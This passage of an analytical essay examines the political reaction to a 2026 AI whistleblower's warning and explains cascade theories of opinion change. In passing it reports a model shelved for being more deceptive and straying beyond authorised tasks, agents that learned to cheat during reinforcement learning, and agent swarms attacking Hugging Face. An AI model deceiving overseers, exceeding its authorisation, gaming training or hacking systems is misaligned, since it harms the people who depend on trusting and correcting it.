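All of these were under way before Coxon posted, but his thread made people pay attention to them. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, writes that the doomsday warnings had "breathed new life" into existing proposals, which seems about right. But when the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" as evidence. At least in writing, they treated the summer's hacks as the better argument. That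 is understandable, since a break-in that OpenAI has admitted is stronger evidence than Coxon's report of what his colleagues believed.

The House of Representatives was due to meet on only four more days before the election. Solender (2026), in *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*, reported on a letter asking the Speaker to keep members in Washington because AI needed urgent action. Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, signalled that the House would do nothing about AI before leaving for six weeks, though he planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. He said that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

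Some critics thought Congress didn't need new laws. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why Democrats were panicking when they could use existing ones. Although they were writing in a left-wing magazine, The American Prospect, they agreed on this point with Trump, who said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate. They also suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because both were spending investors' money so fast.

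Existing law probably covers a fair amount, including break-ins and products that hurt their users. But it mostly works by punishing people after the harm, which is reasonable when a company is hacked but would be impossible after the kind of disaster Coxon described. The financial motive is also plausible, but a company can have one and still be right about the danger.

State governments moved faster. On 18 September Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, signed an executive order to speed up a law the state had already passed, which calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Four days later Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, announced his own plan to regulate AI. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes possible presidential candidates for 2028 as rushing to show that they took the issue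 seriously. Both governors acted after the thread, but the AP report doesn't credit Coxon with their actions. Newsom's order is still the clearest case that month of a government using its legal powers.

### The White House

President Trump's tone changed much more than his policy over the autumn. On 11 September, WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reported that he had largely brushed off concerns and had said the United States must not fall behind China. Three days later, he wrote on Truth Social that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and compared it with the investigations and impeachments he had faced.

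Trump seems to have been answering the companies more than Coxon. Several chief executives had just asked for the industry to slow down, and in his post he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, thought Trump was setting himself up for a fight with the industry's leaders and Congress. Rozen took Trump's remark about existing powers to mean that he probably wouldn't sign a new AI law, which gave senators less reason to make painful compromises in their talks over one.

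The Next Web reports that the Pentagon rejected the warnings. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's share offering must be paused until someone could investigate the whistleblower's claims. His demand was a little surprising, because he had long accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing. He may have been testing whether the company stood by its own warnings, since it could not easily object to an official taking them seriously. The share sale went ahead in November.

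The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, although he had called the danger from AI a hoax three weeks earlier. Creating a task force doesn't by itself require companies to do anything.

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. By then he accepted that there was something to manage, which he had not done in September, but he still opposed the binding rules that most of the worried members of Congress wanted. The change in tone is hard to attribute to Coxon, because two months of other AI news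 had come in between.

The federal government also took some narrower steps. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196* that by late November the country had a national policy on screening nucleic acids, which means checking orders for synthetic genetic material to catch attempts to build a dangerous pathogen. A week later, after advances in breaking current encryption, American security agencies and large technology companies were urging everybody to replace it. These measures address specific dangers and don't depend on anyone's view of whether AI could cause human extinction. They came after Coxon's thread, but nothing about them suggests that it caused them.

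### Amodei's agreement with Coxon

In its first official response, Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Dario Amodei went much further in a CNN interview on 13 September, saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Amodei had also published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. It opened with recursive self-improvement, "including at Anthropic", and the swarm of agents that had attacked Hugging Face, both of which Coxon had raised. The CNN remark was plainly about Coxon. It is less clear whether the essay was a response to his thread, because its title is nearly the same as that of the July staff letter, which Amodei had signed. Amodei may have written most of the essay before the thread and published it when people were listening.

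Coxon and Amodei disagreed about what to do. Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, Anthropic would choose its own pace while outside evaluators watched. paddo judged that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing", since Amodei had accepted Coxon's view of the problem and then proposed the opposite response.

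That judgment is partly right. Coxon's main complaint was that private companies should not be making the decision, and Amodei left it with Anthropic. But Amodei took a financial risk by largely agreeing with Coxon. Rozen reports that AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September after leaders of some of the largest companies called for a slower pace, and Anthropic was weeks away from selling its own shares. Amodei's agreement also made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a junior employee who had misunderstood his workplace.

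The companies also started lobbying for particular laws. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the bipartisan Senate talks. On 23 September, technology chief executives urged the United Nations to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

Anthropic had been privately circulating its own draft bill in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough"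 and promised to rewrite it.

The test for blocking a model looks like the most serious weakness. Coxon feared systems that nobody understands well, and it is very hard to prove to a judge that such a system poses an imminent danger when experts can't say how it works. The high bar fits poorly with Amodei's public agreement with Coxon a month earlier, though it is defensible because a power to stop products on suspicion is easy to abuse. The draft is better evidence than the CNN interview of what rules Anthropic was prepared to accept.

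### OpenAI shelves a model

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that it had been more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

The delay was a sacrifice for OpenAI, unlike most of what the companies said that autumn. But OpenAI attributed it to the test results, and it had already slowed the original Astra in August, before anybody outside the field had heard of Coxon. Public attention may have made it more embarrassing to release a model with known problems. The delay was fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

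### Lab staff who backed a ban

Coxon had ended his thread by asking researchers to call for different conditions. Two weeks later, several current employees of AI companies did so by endorsing the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had just unveiled.

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would permanently ban such systems. It would also halt work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying a model. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

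The first half of the definition might be hard to apply, because models already exceed people at many cognitive tasks, and someone would have to decide which abilities count and how many are required.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, supported the bill on the grounds that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, went further than Hubinger, saying in a personal capacity that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Both men still had their jobs, unlike Coxon, and were doing roughly what he had asked, but Fortune doesn't say whether either was responding to his thread.

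By late October, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter. The timing alone is not enough to connect the dismissals to Coxon or to anyone's public statements.

### How to measure a limit on AI

By late November the companies had moved from discussing whether to slow down to discussing how to measure their speed. OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved over the years, asked other labs to do the same, and suggested using perplexity to set a pace.

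Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the next three words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

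On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Each limit would be lifted only when a lab could show adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea they credited to Jakub Pachocki. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that labs can calculate early, before the model becomes a product. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

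Kaplan's last objection seems particularly strong. Perplexity mainly measures what a model learns in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at long tasks without making it any better at predicting text, so a lab that had reached its perplexity limit could keep improving its models that way. It would then rely more on the stage of training in which models can learn to cheat, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. A perplexity limit might still be useful alongside other limits, but on its own it could make the problem worse.

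Amodei published a second essay on pacing in the same period. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that the essay listed five things AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. OpenAI had agreed to let at least some outside evaluators work inside the company.

Publishing figures and letting evaluators in were modest but real steps, and rivals had not usually compared such figures in public. Agreeing on a limit would be a much bigger step, and by 4 December the two companies hadn't settled on what to measure. Coxon had written in September that he was optimistic about American labs coordinating, so he might see these steps as partly confirming his view. But the July letter had called for tools to pace AI development six weeks before he resigned, and the companies were still using its terms.

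### The midterm elections

AI risk entered the campaign for the November midterms mainly as a promise to act in 2027. In September, many Democrats told Solender they would deal with it then if they won control of one or both chambers. Joe Morelle of New York said it should be among the top priorities of the next Congress. Greg Landsman of Ohio called it "so straightforward" compared with the national debt, saying that everybody wanted regulation, including the industry. That was optimistic, given that Klobuchar and Cruz couldn't agree on a bill even with OpenAI's support.

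Views on the issue didn't follow party lines. Sanders attended a conference on it alongside Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Trump, while Trump and the House Speaker disagreed with many of their own voters' favourite commentators. So a candidate couldn't assume that talking about superintelligence would please one party's supporters and annoy the other's.

This evidence doesn't establish whether fear of AI decided anyone's vote. Politicians' promises in September show what they thought might be popular, and voters who were angry about AI had more immediate things to be angry about, such as electricity bills.

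### Berlinski's prediction

In a comment published with Josh of Arc's essay of 12 September, the writer Claire Berlinski called the episode "a minor social media brouhaha" and predicted that it would have no effect in Congress, which she considered the place that mattered. She also expected nothing useful from Trump.

If Berlinski meant that Congress would not legislate, she was right for at least the first three months. The Senate talks stalled in September. In late November senators were still calling for action, according to Mowshowitz, and in early December Amodei was still explaining what a law should contain. Taken literally, her prediction had already failed, because Sanders had cited the thread in his letter to the entire Senate and dozens of members had called for action. But she can't have meant that nobody in Congress would talk about the issue.

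The thread may even have made a law less likely in the short run. Before 8 September, a modest bill with some testing requirements might have looked like a decent compromise. Afterwards, people who had just heard that AI could kill everyone had reason to ask for more, and a bill that overrode state laws in return for a vague duty of care looked like a poor compromise. This is speculation, and the long-running disagreement over state laws could have made the talks fail even without the thread.

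A new law wouldn't have been clear evidence against Berlinski either, because all the main proposals had begun before the thread. A better test may be the select committee on AI that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed after it. Ted Lieu had privately made a similar suggestion to House Democratic leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, was undecided in September, but most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance if Democrats won the House. No such committee could begin work before the new Congress met in January 2027.

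## What a preference cascade is, and who said AI risk was going through one

Berlinski considered the episode a minor brouhaha, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter about AI, thought people were finally admitting what they had believed for some time. In the edition published about two days after Coxon's thread, he wrote that a "preference cascade" over AI risk had begun before the resignation and that Coxon had turned it into an avalanche.

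In a preference cascade, people already hold a view but keep it to themselves because they could lose something by saying it. When a few of them speak, speaking becomes less risky for the others, so more of them speak, and so on. If Mowshowitz was right, September 2026 changed what people said about AI much more than what they thought about it. Most of the other explanations offered that week imply that opinions did change, and some imply that the change might not last.

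### Why revolutions surprise everyone

The theory comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who wanted to know why some revolutions surprise everyone but look inevitable afterwards. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he examined France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79.

In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In May 1978 the Empress Farah had to ask who Khomeini was. Khomeini told close associates that spring that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. Early in 1917 Lenin, speaking in Switzerland, predicted that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia, but it came within weeks. These people had good information and strong reasons to judge the situation correctly.

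Kuran's explanation is that people could observe only what others said and did in public. He distinguishes a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from their public preference, the position they express. Preference falsification is expressing a position that differs from the private one. If enough people do this, a government that almost everyone hates can look popular, and the people who hate it can't tell how many others agree with them.

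In this theory, people weigh their reputation and their integrity when they decide what to say. A political stand can bring them friends, support and a sense of importance, or it can get them punished. Integrity matters because people suffer when they say things they don't believe. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences, and that how much it bothers them depends on the person and the context.

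In modeling how people decide whether to speak, Kuran deliberately leaves out how much they would enjoy living under the new order. One person among millions has almost no effect on the outcome, so he assumes that people ignore that effect. This assumption explains why millions of people who want the same change can all stay silent.

### The mathematics of speaking out

Let 0 stand for the status quo and 1 for the change that the opposition wants. Each person has a private preference x somewhere between 0 and 1, and expects some share S of the public to side with the opposition. In Kuran's model, a person sides publicly with the opposition when

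F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F(S) is the reputational benefit of siding with the opposition, which grows with the opposition's share, S. f(1 − S) is the benefit of siding with the government, which grows with the government's share. N is the value of integrity, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one.

Kuran leaves the exact shapes of these functions open. In the simplest case, they all rise in straight lines at the same rate, and supporting a side that nobody else supports is worth the same for either side. Most of the terms then cancel, and a person is ready to speak out when

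x + S ≥ 1

A person sides publicly with the opposition when their private preference and the share of the public they expect to do the same add up to at least 1. Somebody with a private preference of 0.7 will speak once they expect at least 30% of the public to be on the same side, so their threshold is 30%. Somebody at 0.9 has a threshold of only 10%.

A person's threshold could fall because they change their mind, so that x goes up, or because the penalty for speaking falls. Suppose that supporting the status quo comes with an extra reward b, such as a better chance of keeping one's job. The condition becomes x + S ≥ 1 + b/2, so removing the reward lowers everyone's threshold by b/2, even though nobody has changed their mind.

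S also matters, and it is only an estimate, so people who wrongly believe that a crowd agrees with them will behave as if it did. Some journalists treated the thread's view count as a count of supporters. A reader who made the same mistake could have become more willing to speak, even if most people who saw the thread thought it was nonsense.

### Ten people and one small change

The idea of thresholds comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who published a model of crowd behaviour in 1978. He imagined 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 starts a riot, the person at 1 joins, then the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as peaceful apart from one troublemaker, although the crowds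 differ only in one person's threshold.

Kuran combined this with hidden opinions. *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a short Living Economics guide to his work named after his 1995 book, calls the ordered list of thresholds a "threshold sequence". His well-known illustration has ten people. Each threshold in the table is the share of the group that must already be speaking before that person will join.

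| Person | Threshold at first | What they do | Threshold after B's changes | Share already speaking | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | Speaks | 0% | 0% | Speaks |
| B | 20% | Stays silent | 10% | 10% | Speaks |
| C | 20% | Stays silent | 20% | 20% | Speaks |
| D | 30% | Stays silent | 30% | 30% | Speaks |
| E | 40% | Stays silent | 40% | 40% | Speaks |
| F | 50% | Stays silent | 50% | 50% | Speaks |
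| G | 60% | Stays silent | 60% | 60% | Speaks |
| H | 70% | Stays silent | 70% | 70% | Speaks |
| I | 80% | Stays silent | 80% | 80% | Speaks |
| J | 100% | Stays silent | 100% | 90% | Stays silent |

At first only A speaks, which means 10% of the group is speaking. Everyone else will speak only if at least 20% already are, so nobody joins. Then B's threshold drops from 20% to 10%, perhaps because of a bad week at work. B joins A, which brings the share to 20%. That is enough for C to join, and the others follow until nine of the ten are speaking.

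An observer who counted opponents beforehand would have found one in ten and concluded that the status quo was safe. To predict the cascade, the observer would have needed to know everyone's threshold. If C's threshold had been 30% rather than 20%, the same change in B would have led only two people to speak out. Thresholds therefore have to be close together for opposition to spread, as Living Economics explains.

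Some people's voices also count for more than others'. In his 1989 paper, Kuran gives each person a weight, so that a lieutenant stationed in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote area. Suppose A is prominent enough to count for 20% of the group and the other nine share the remaining 80% equally. Then B and C join at once, even though their thresholds haven't changed, and the cascade again runs all the way to I. Evan Hubinger was still leading alignment science at Anthropic when he endorsed Coxon's warning, so colleagues might reasonably have given his voice more weight than that of someone who had just left.

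### Nine speakers don't mean nine believers

People who talk about preference cascades often forget that, in the ten-person example, anybody with a threshold above 50% would vote for the status quo in a secret ballot. In the simple version of the model, where x + S ≥ 1, a person's threshold is 1 − x, so a threshold above 50% means a private preference x below 0.5.

After B's change, A, B, C, D and E speak out for change and believe what they say. F is indifferent. G, H and I also speak out for change, but they privately oppose it and are responding to reputational pressure, which by then favours supporting it. The same process that lets B, C, D and E be honest leads G, H and I to start hiding their real views. Public speech, which had greatly understated support for change, now overstates it.

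There was at least a hint of this in Congress in September. A senior Democrat who supported a special committee on AI told Axios that Coxon was wrong, but would only say so anonymously. That may have been ordinary caution about talking to a reporter. But before September, an anonymous lawmaker was more likely to be hiding fear of AI than doubt that it was dangerous.

Kuran contrasts his theory with an earlier one by Gordon Tullock, in which people care about personal gain and not about integrity. On Tullock's view, supporters of a regime should desert it as soon as the other side offers more. Kuran points out that some of the Shah's supporters held out at great risk even after he fell, which he explains by their unwillingness to betray their beliefs. Tullock's theory may still describe some politicians fairly well. Lambert thinks that many of those who spoke up after the thread were "bandwagoning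 on a rising issue", which a politician could do without having secretly feared AI.

### The trouble with hindsight

After a revolution, people voice grievances they had kept quiet about. Kuran writes that historians then have so much material that "almost any writer with a modicum of imagination" can explain why the revolution had to happen. He thinks this leads them to overestimate what anyone could have known at the time.

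People who join a movement as it grows then portray themselves as long-time members, according to *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, a blog post that summarises *Now Out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 article on Eastern Europe. Their claims encourage still more people to switch. They also make it hard to test the theory by asking people what they used to think, because someone who became worried about AI on 9 September 2026 has an incentive to say they had been worried for years.

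For that reason, a preference cascade is easy to diagnose after the fact but hard to prove. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) traces how commentators carried these models from Granovetter and Kuran to talk of a "Twitter Revolution" in the Arab Spring, and argues that important things were lost in the process. Applying them to AI risk is arguably a further stretch. People in Washington or San Francisco who said that AI might kill people risked things like ridicule, a damaged career or an awkward relationship with an employer, rather than a visit from the secret police. Such risks can keep people quiet, but they would have to be quite common to explain a change in how a whole country talks about AI.

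The model also allows only two public positions, so it can't distinguish Iran, where the fiercest opponents spoke first and moderates joined later, from the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, which began moderately and grew fiercer. The order in the AI case looks more like Iran's, because people who expected extinction had been speaking openly for years before people with milder worries joined in. The newcomers often used the same words but didn't necessarily mean the same thing by them. Lambert complains that people who talk about "existential risks" from AI have very different outcomes in mind, though he exempts Hubinger because "kill all humans" is at least clear.

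### Whom Mowshowitz had in mind

Mowshowitz used the phrase several times in his newsletter of about 10 September. He first applied it to unnamed people who were finally admitting that AI "might well kill everyone". He later used "a key part of the preference cascade" to describe Hubinger and others at Anthropic, who were becoming louder about how little control they had over the situation. Elsewhere he separated the worries of Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, and Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, from the "Coxon preference cascade".

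He describes staff at the AI companies most clearly, and the theory is also most likely to be true of them. Coxon's thread claimed that senior people were more frightened in private than they admitted to the press, which describes preference falsification. The staff who signed July's letter anonymously are a milder case, since they stated their view but many apparently didn't want it connected to them.

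Hubinger himself, however, is a poor example. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, cites The Washington Post as saying that Hubinger had been posting warnings like this for years. In a 2022 talk, he guessed that a model which thought it could kill us "just murders us". In Kuran's terms, his threshold was close to zero. The difference in September was that his reply to Coxon got about 41 million views. Gaining an audience can make someone look as if they have only just dared to speak, but Hubinger had not been falsifying his preferences.

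Dean Ball fits the theory better. Ball, a policy writer who once advised the Trump White House on AI (and not the Prospect essayist of the same surname), published an apology about a week before the newsletter. As Mowshowitz understood it, Ball had had real worries about catastrophic risk for some time but played them down, partly because of the people he was trying to work with. Mowshowitz thought this in many ways went further than staying silent. It is close to a textbook case, because Ball's public position didn't match his private view, which his audience would have disliked. Ball was sceptical about superintelligence throughout, though, so the fear he had hidden was milder than Coxon's. The apology also came before the thread, which supports Mowshowitz's claim that the cascade was already under way by then.

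Mowshowitz was probably right to put Roose and Türk in a separate category. Roose wrote that for years he had taken comfort in the idea that AI systems would become more virtuous as they became smarter, and that he no longer could. He was describing a change of mind, much like that of Joshua Gans, the economist who had said in advance what evidence would worry him. Türk said that he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He may have reached that view by himself, but his wording suggests that the insiders influenced him.

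His claim that "everyone" was now saying it out loud was weaker. *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026) cites a BBC report that insiders at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind called the extinction warnings vague. A preference cascade doesn't require unanimity, and in the ten-person example J never speaks. But if a large share of lab staff sincerely thought the warnings were poor, the staff didn't share a single hidden opinion. There may have been a frightened group that had kept quiet and an unconvinced group that had little reason to speak until reporters asked.

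Newton thinks the mainstream had largely dismissed existential risk as a fantasy, which he finds understandable because AI companies had obvious commercial reasons to exaggerate it. People who think a risk is a fantasy aren't hiding a fear of it. If that describes most of the public before the summer, a preference cascade could explain what happened among researchers, policy writers and perhaps some politicians, but it can't explain much about ordinary readers of the thread.

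### Information cascades

In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described a different process, the information cascade, in which people say what they believe but believe it mainly because others seem to.

Suppose that a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that each person privately gets one piece of evidence about it, which is right 70% of the time. People announce their conclusions one after another. Anna's evidence supports the claim, so she endorses it. Ben's evidence does too, so he also endorses it. Carla's evidence points the other way, but she can work out what Anna and Ben must have seen. She compares how likely this combination of evidence is in each case:

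- if the claim is true: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147
- if the claim is false: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063

The probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.147 ÷ (0.147 + 0.063), or 70%. One of the two earlier pieces of evidence cancels out Carla's own, and the other still supports the claim, so she sensibly ignores what she saw and endorses the claim.

Carla would have endorsed the claim whatever her evidence was, so the next person learns nothing from her endorsement. Everyone after her is therefore in the same position she was. After 100 people have agreed, the public record contains only Anna's and Ben's evidence, which supports about 84% confidence (0.49 ÷ 0.58). An onlooker who mistook the 100 endorsements for 100 independent judgments would be almost certain that the claim was true.

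The group can also end up wrong, even if everyone in it is sensible and honest. If the claim is false, there is a 9% chance that the first two people both get misleading evidence, in which case everyone after them repeats the mistake. When the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the next pair. Including those restarts, the group accepts a false claim about 16% of the time.

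Something like this could easily have happened among the thread's readers. Few of them could examine an unreleased AI model, so they relied on those who could. Axios admitted that it couldn't validate the warnings but thought it reckless to ignore insiders. A reader who then relied on Axios, and a member of Congress who relied on worried constituents, would add endorsements without adding evidence.

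It could also have happened inside the labs. Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton backed Coxon within about two days, but they worked at the same company and presumably talked to each other about this constantly. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion separately. Lambert writes that his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly share his impression of a "religious energy" at the labs. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill called his reply to Coxon "The contagion of fear" (linked in Willison, 2026), and the title suggests that the fear could have spread from person to person.

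However, an information cascade inside the labs wouldn't rule out a preference cascade outside them. Staff could have picked up a sincere fear from one another, hidden it from journalists for years and then admitted it in September. Mowshowitz would then be right about what they had been hiding, but it would still be unclear whether they had good reasons for their fear.

### Availability cascades

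The third kind of chain also comes from Kuran, in a 1999 article with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and Kuran and Sunstein argued that this habit can reinforce itself. A claim that people hear often starts to seem plausible, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. In their account, people may also repeat a popular worry to seem caring or well informed.

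To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a woman thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in her lifetime, and she raises her estimate by one percentage point each time she reads a warning about it. After seeing Coxon's most famous sentence in ten news reports, she is at 12%. All ten reports quoted the same post, so someone who kept track of sources would have raised the estimate only once, to 3%.

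People who hear a story may retell it. Suppose each telling leads, on average, to 0.8 more. The story then dies out after an average of 5 tellings, counting the first (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). At 0.95, the average is 20. Above 1, the number of tellings keeps growing until there are no new people left to hear the story. A slightly more quotable sentence or a slightly more receptive audience can therefore make a warning spread much further.

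Lichtenberg favours something like this explanation, which he calls "less comfortable". He stresses that the original claim may still be true, because a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was more credible than Hinton or Mrinank Sharma. Lichtenberg also mentions the finding that essentially arbitrary events, such as which accounts happen to amplify a post early on, often trigger information cascades. This would explain why Coxon's warning took off when earlier, fairly similar ones had not.

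The idea of an availability cascade is less good at explaining why one started with Coxon's thread and not with an earlier warning. Any of those warnings could have started one, and well-known people repeated the 2023 statement on extinction a fair amount. The difference may be luck, but luck could explain any single success, so that explanation is difficult to test. Lichtenberg partly avoids this problem by adding that anger about data centres had prepared the audience, which would make a cascade easier to start in 2026 than in 2023.

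### Lambert's dry ground and Lichtenberg's open window

Lambert's explanation depends on what was happening in AI at the time. For years, he writes, people's warnings about AI risk drew some attention within their own community and then faded, because people outside it weren't receptive. In his account, the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result led more and more people outside the industry to start thinking that perhaps they should care about AI. Coxon then posted his thread without knowing what would happen.

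The remaining cause was fear, which Lambert calls "the simplest story, the one people cannot look away from". He had expected more people to take AI safety seriously, and thinks this was inevitable as the technology became more powerful, but he couldn't have predicted which set of views they would latch onto. They chose one of the most extreme, that there is a moderate probability of mass extinction. He would rather people debated biological risks and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

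This differs from a preference cascade because the people Lambert describes had few hidden views to reveal. They hadn't thought much about AI until that summer, when they had new information and then came across a vivid story that made sense of it. The two explanations can apply to different people. Lab employees who shared Coxon's views might have been hiding them, while readers elsewhere were becoming worried for the first time.

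Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, gives a similar account but calls the change a "vibe shift". He attributes it to the attack on Hugging Face and the general turn in public opinion against AI, which he thought was moving in only one direction. The term labels the change without giving a mechanism, so it is compatible with almost any explanation. But Newton's own reaction helps show how unpredictable the change was. He covers AI for a living, yet Coxon's post made little impression on him at first because Anthropic employees had resigned over safety before.

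Lichtenberg also uses the Overton window, an idea developed in the 1990s by Joseph Overton, a policy analyst at a libertarian think tank in Michigan. The window is the range of positions on an issue that are politically safe to hold at a given time, and it moves as people repeat ideas that once sounded fringe. Lichtenberg argues that the possibility of human extinction from AI had long been outside the window. Researchers had discussed it for years, but it was mostly absent from the Senate floor until Sanders and Cruz, from opposite ends of American politics, both took it up.

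That seems right as a description, but it doesn't identify a cause. Lichtenberg himself writes that the window was more open than ever "for some reason". A window could open because politicians who had always been worried felt safe to say so, which would be a preference cascade, or because voters had become worried and politicians followed them. The Overton window mainly describes the limits on public speech, and people can think those limits are stricter or looser than they are.

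### How to tell the explanations apart

Each of these accounts has fairly clear implications for what people privately thought, what they said and how long the concern should last. None is precise enough for exact forecasts, though, and Lambert and Lichtenberg didn't write theirs as predictions.

| Explanation | Private opinion | Public speech | How long concern lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference cascade (Mowshowitz) | Already worried before September; changes little | Jumps to match private opinion, and may overshoot it | Long, unless speaking becomes costly again |
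| Information cascade | Changes, because people defer to others | Changes along with belief | Until strong public evidence points the other way |
| Availability cascade (Lichtenberg) | Becomes more worried as coverage increases | Rises with coverage, and adds to it | Fades when coverage does |
| Dry ground and a spark (Lambert) | Becomes more worried over the summer, as AI advances and causes incidents | Stays fairly quiet, then jumps after a vivid warning | As long as AI keeps producing alarming news |
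| Overton window (Lichtenberg) | Could change or stay the same | Politicians say things they once avoided | Until the range of safe positions moves again |

The last column needs explaining. After a preference cascade, people know how many others agree with them and can't easily forget it, which should make the new openness fairly durable. But Kuran also observes that revolutionary governments tend to crack down even on people who risked their lives for the revolution, and suggests this is because the new rulers remember how quickly support for the old ones collapsed. A public consensus that includes people like G, H and I can collapse as fast as it formed.

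Information cascades are fragile for a different reason. In the example with Anna and Ben, the agreement of 100 people rested on two pieces of evidence, so two equally good pieces of public evidence against the claim would bring everyone back to even odds. If concern about AI was an information cascade, a well-conducted study showing that models were safer than people thought should have had a large effect, though it should have mattered much less to people who had been privately worried for years for their own reasons.

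Lambert's account and Mowshowitz's differ on timing. If Lambert is right, private worry should have risen through July and August, after the Hugging Face incident and before anyone had heard of Coxon. In a pure preference cascade, private worry should already have been high, perhaps as early as 2025, and anonymous surveys should have picked it up while public figures were still quiet. In an availability cascade, private worry would start rising in the week of 8 September, then rise and fall with the number of news stories.

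Private opinion is the hardest thing to measure, because people may also hide their views from pollsters. One way around this is a list experiment. Researchers give half of their sample four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI could kill everyone". If the first half agree with 2.0 statements on average and the second half with 2.4, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has admitted it.

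Suppose only 25% agree when an interviewer asks them directly. Then about 15% of people are hiding their view. In a preference cascade, the direct figure should rise from 25% towards 40% while the list figure stays near 40%. In an information or availability cascade, both figures should rise. A single direct question, asked only after the thread, can't distinguish these cases, because in all of them more people end up telling an interviewer that they are afraid of AI.

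## Whether opinion changed: polls and rival explanations

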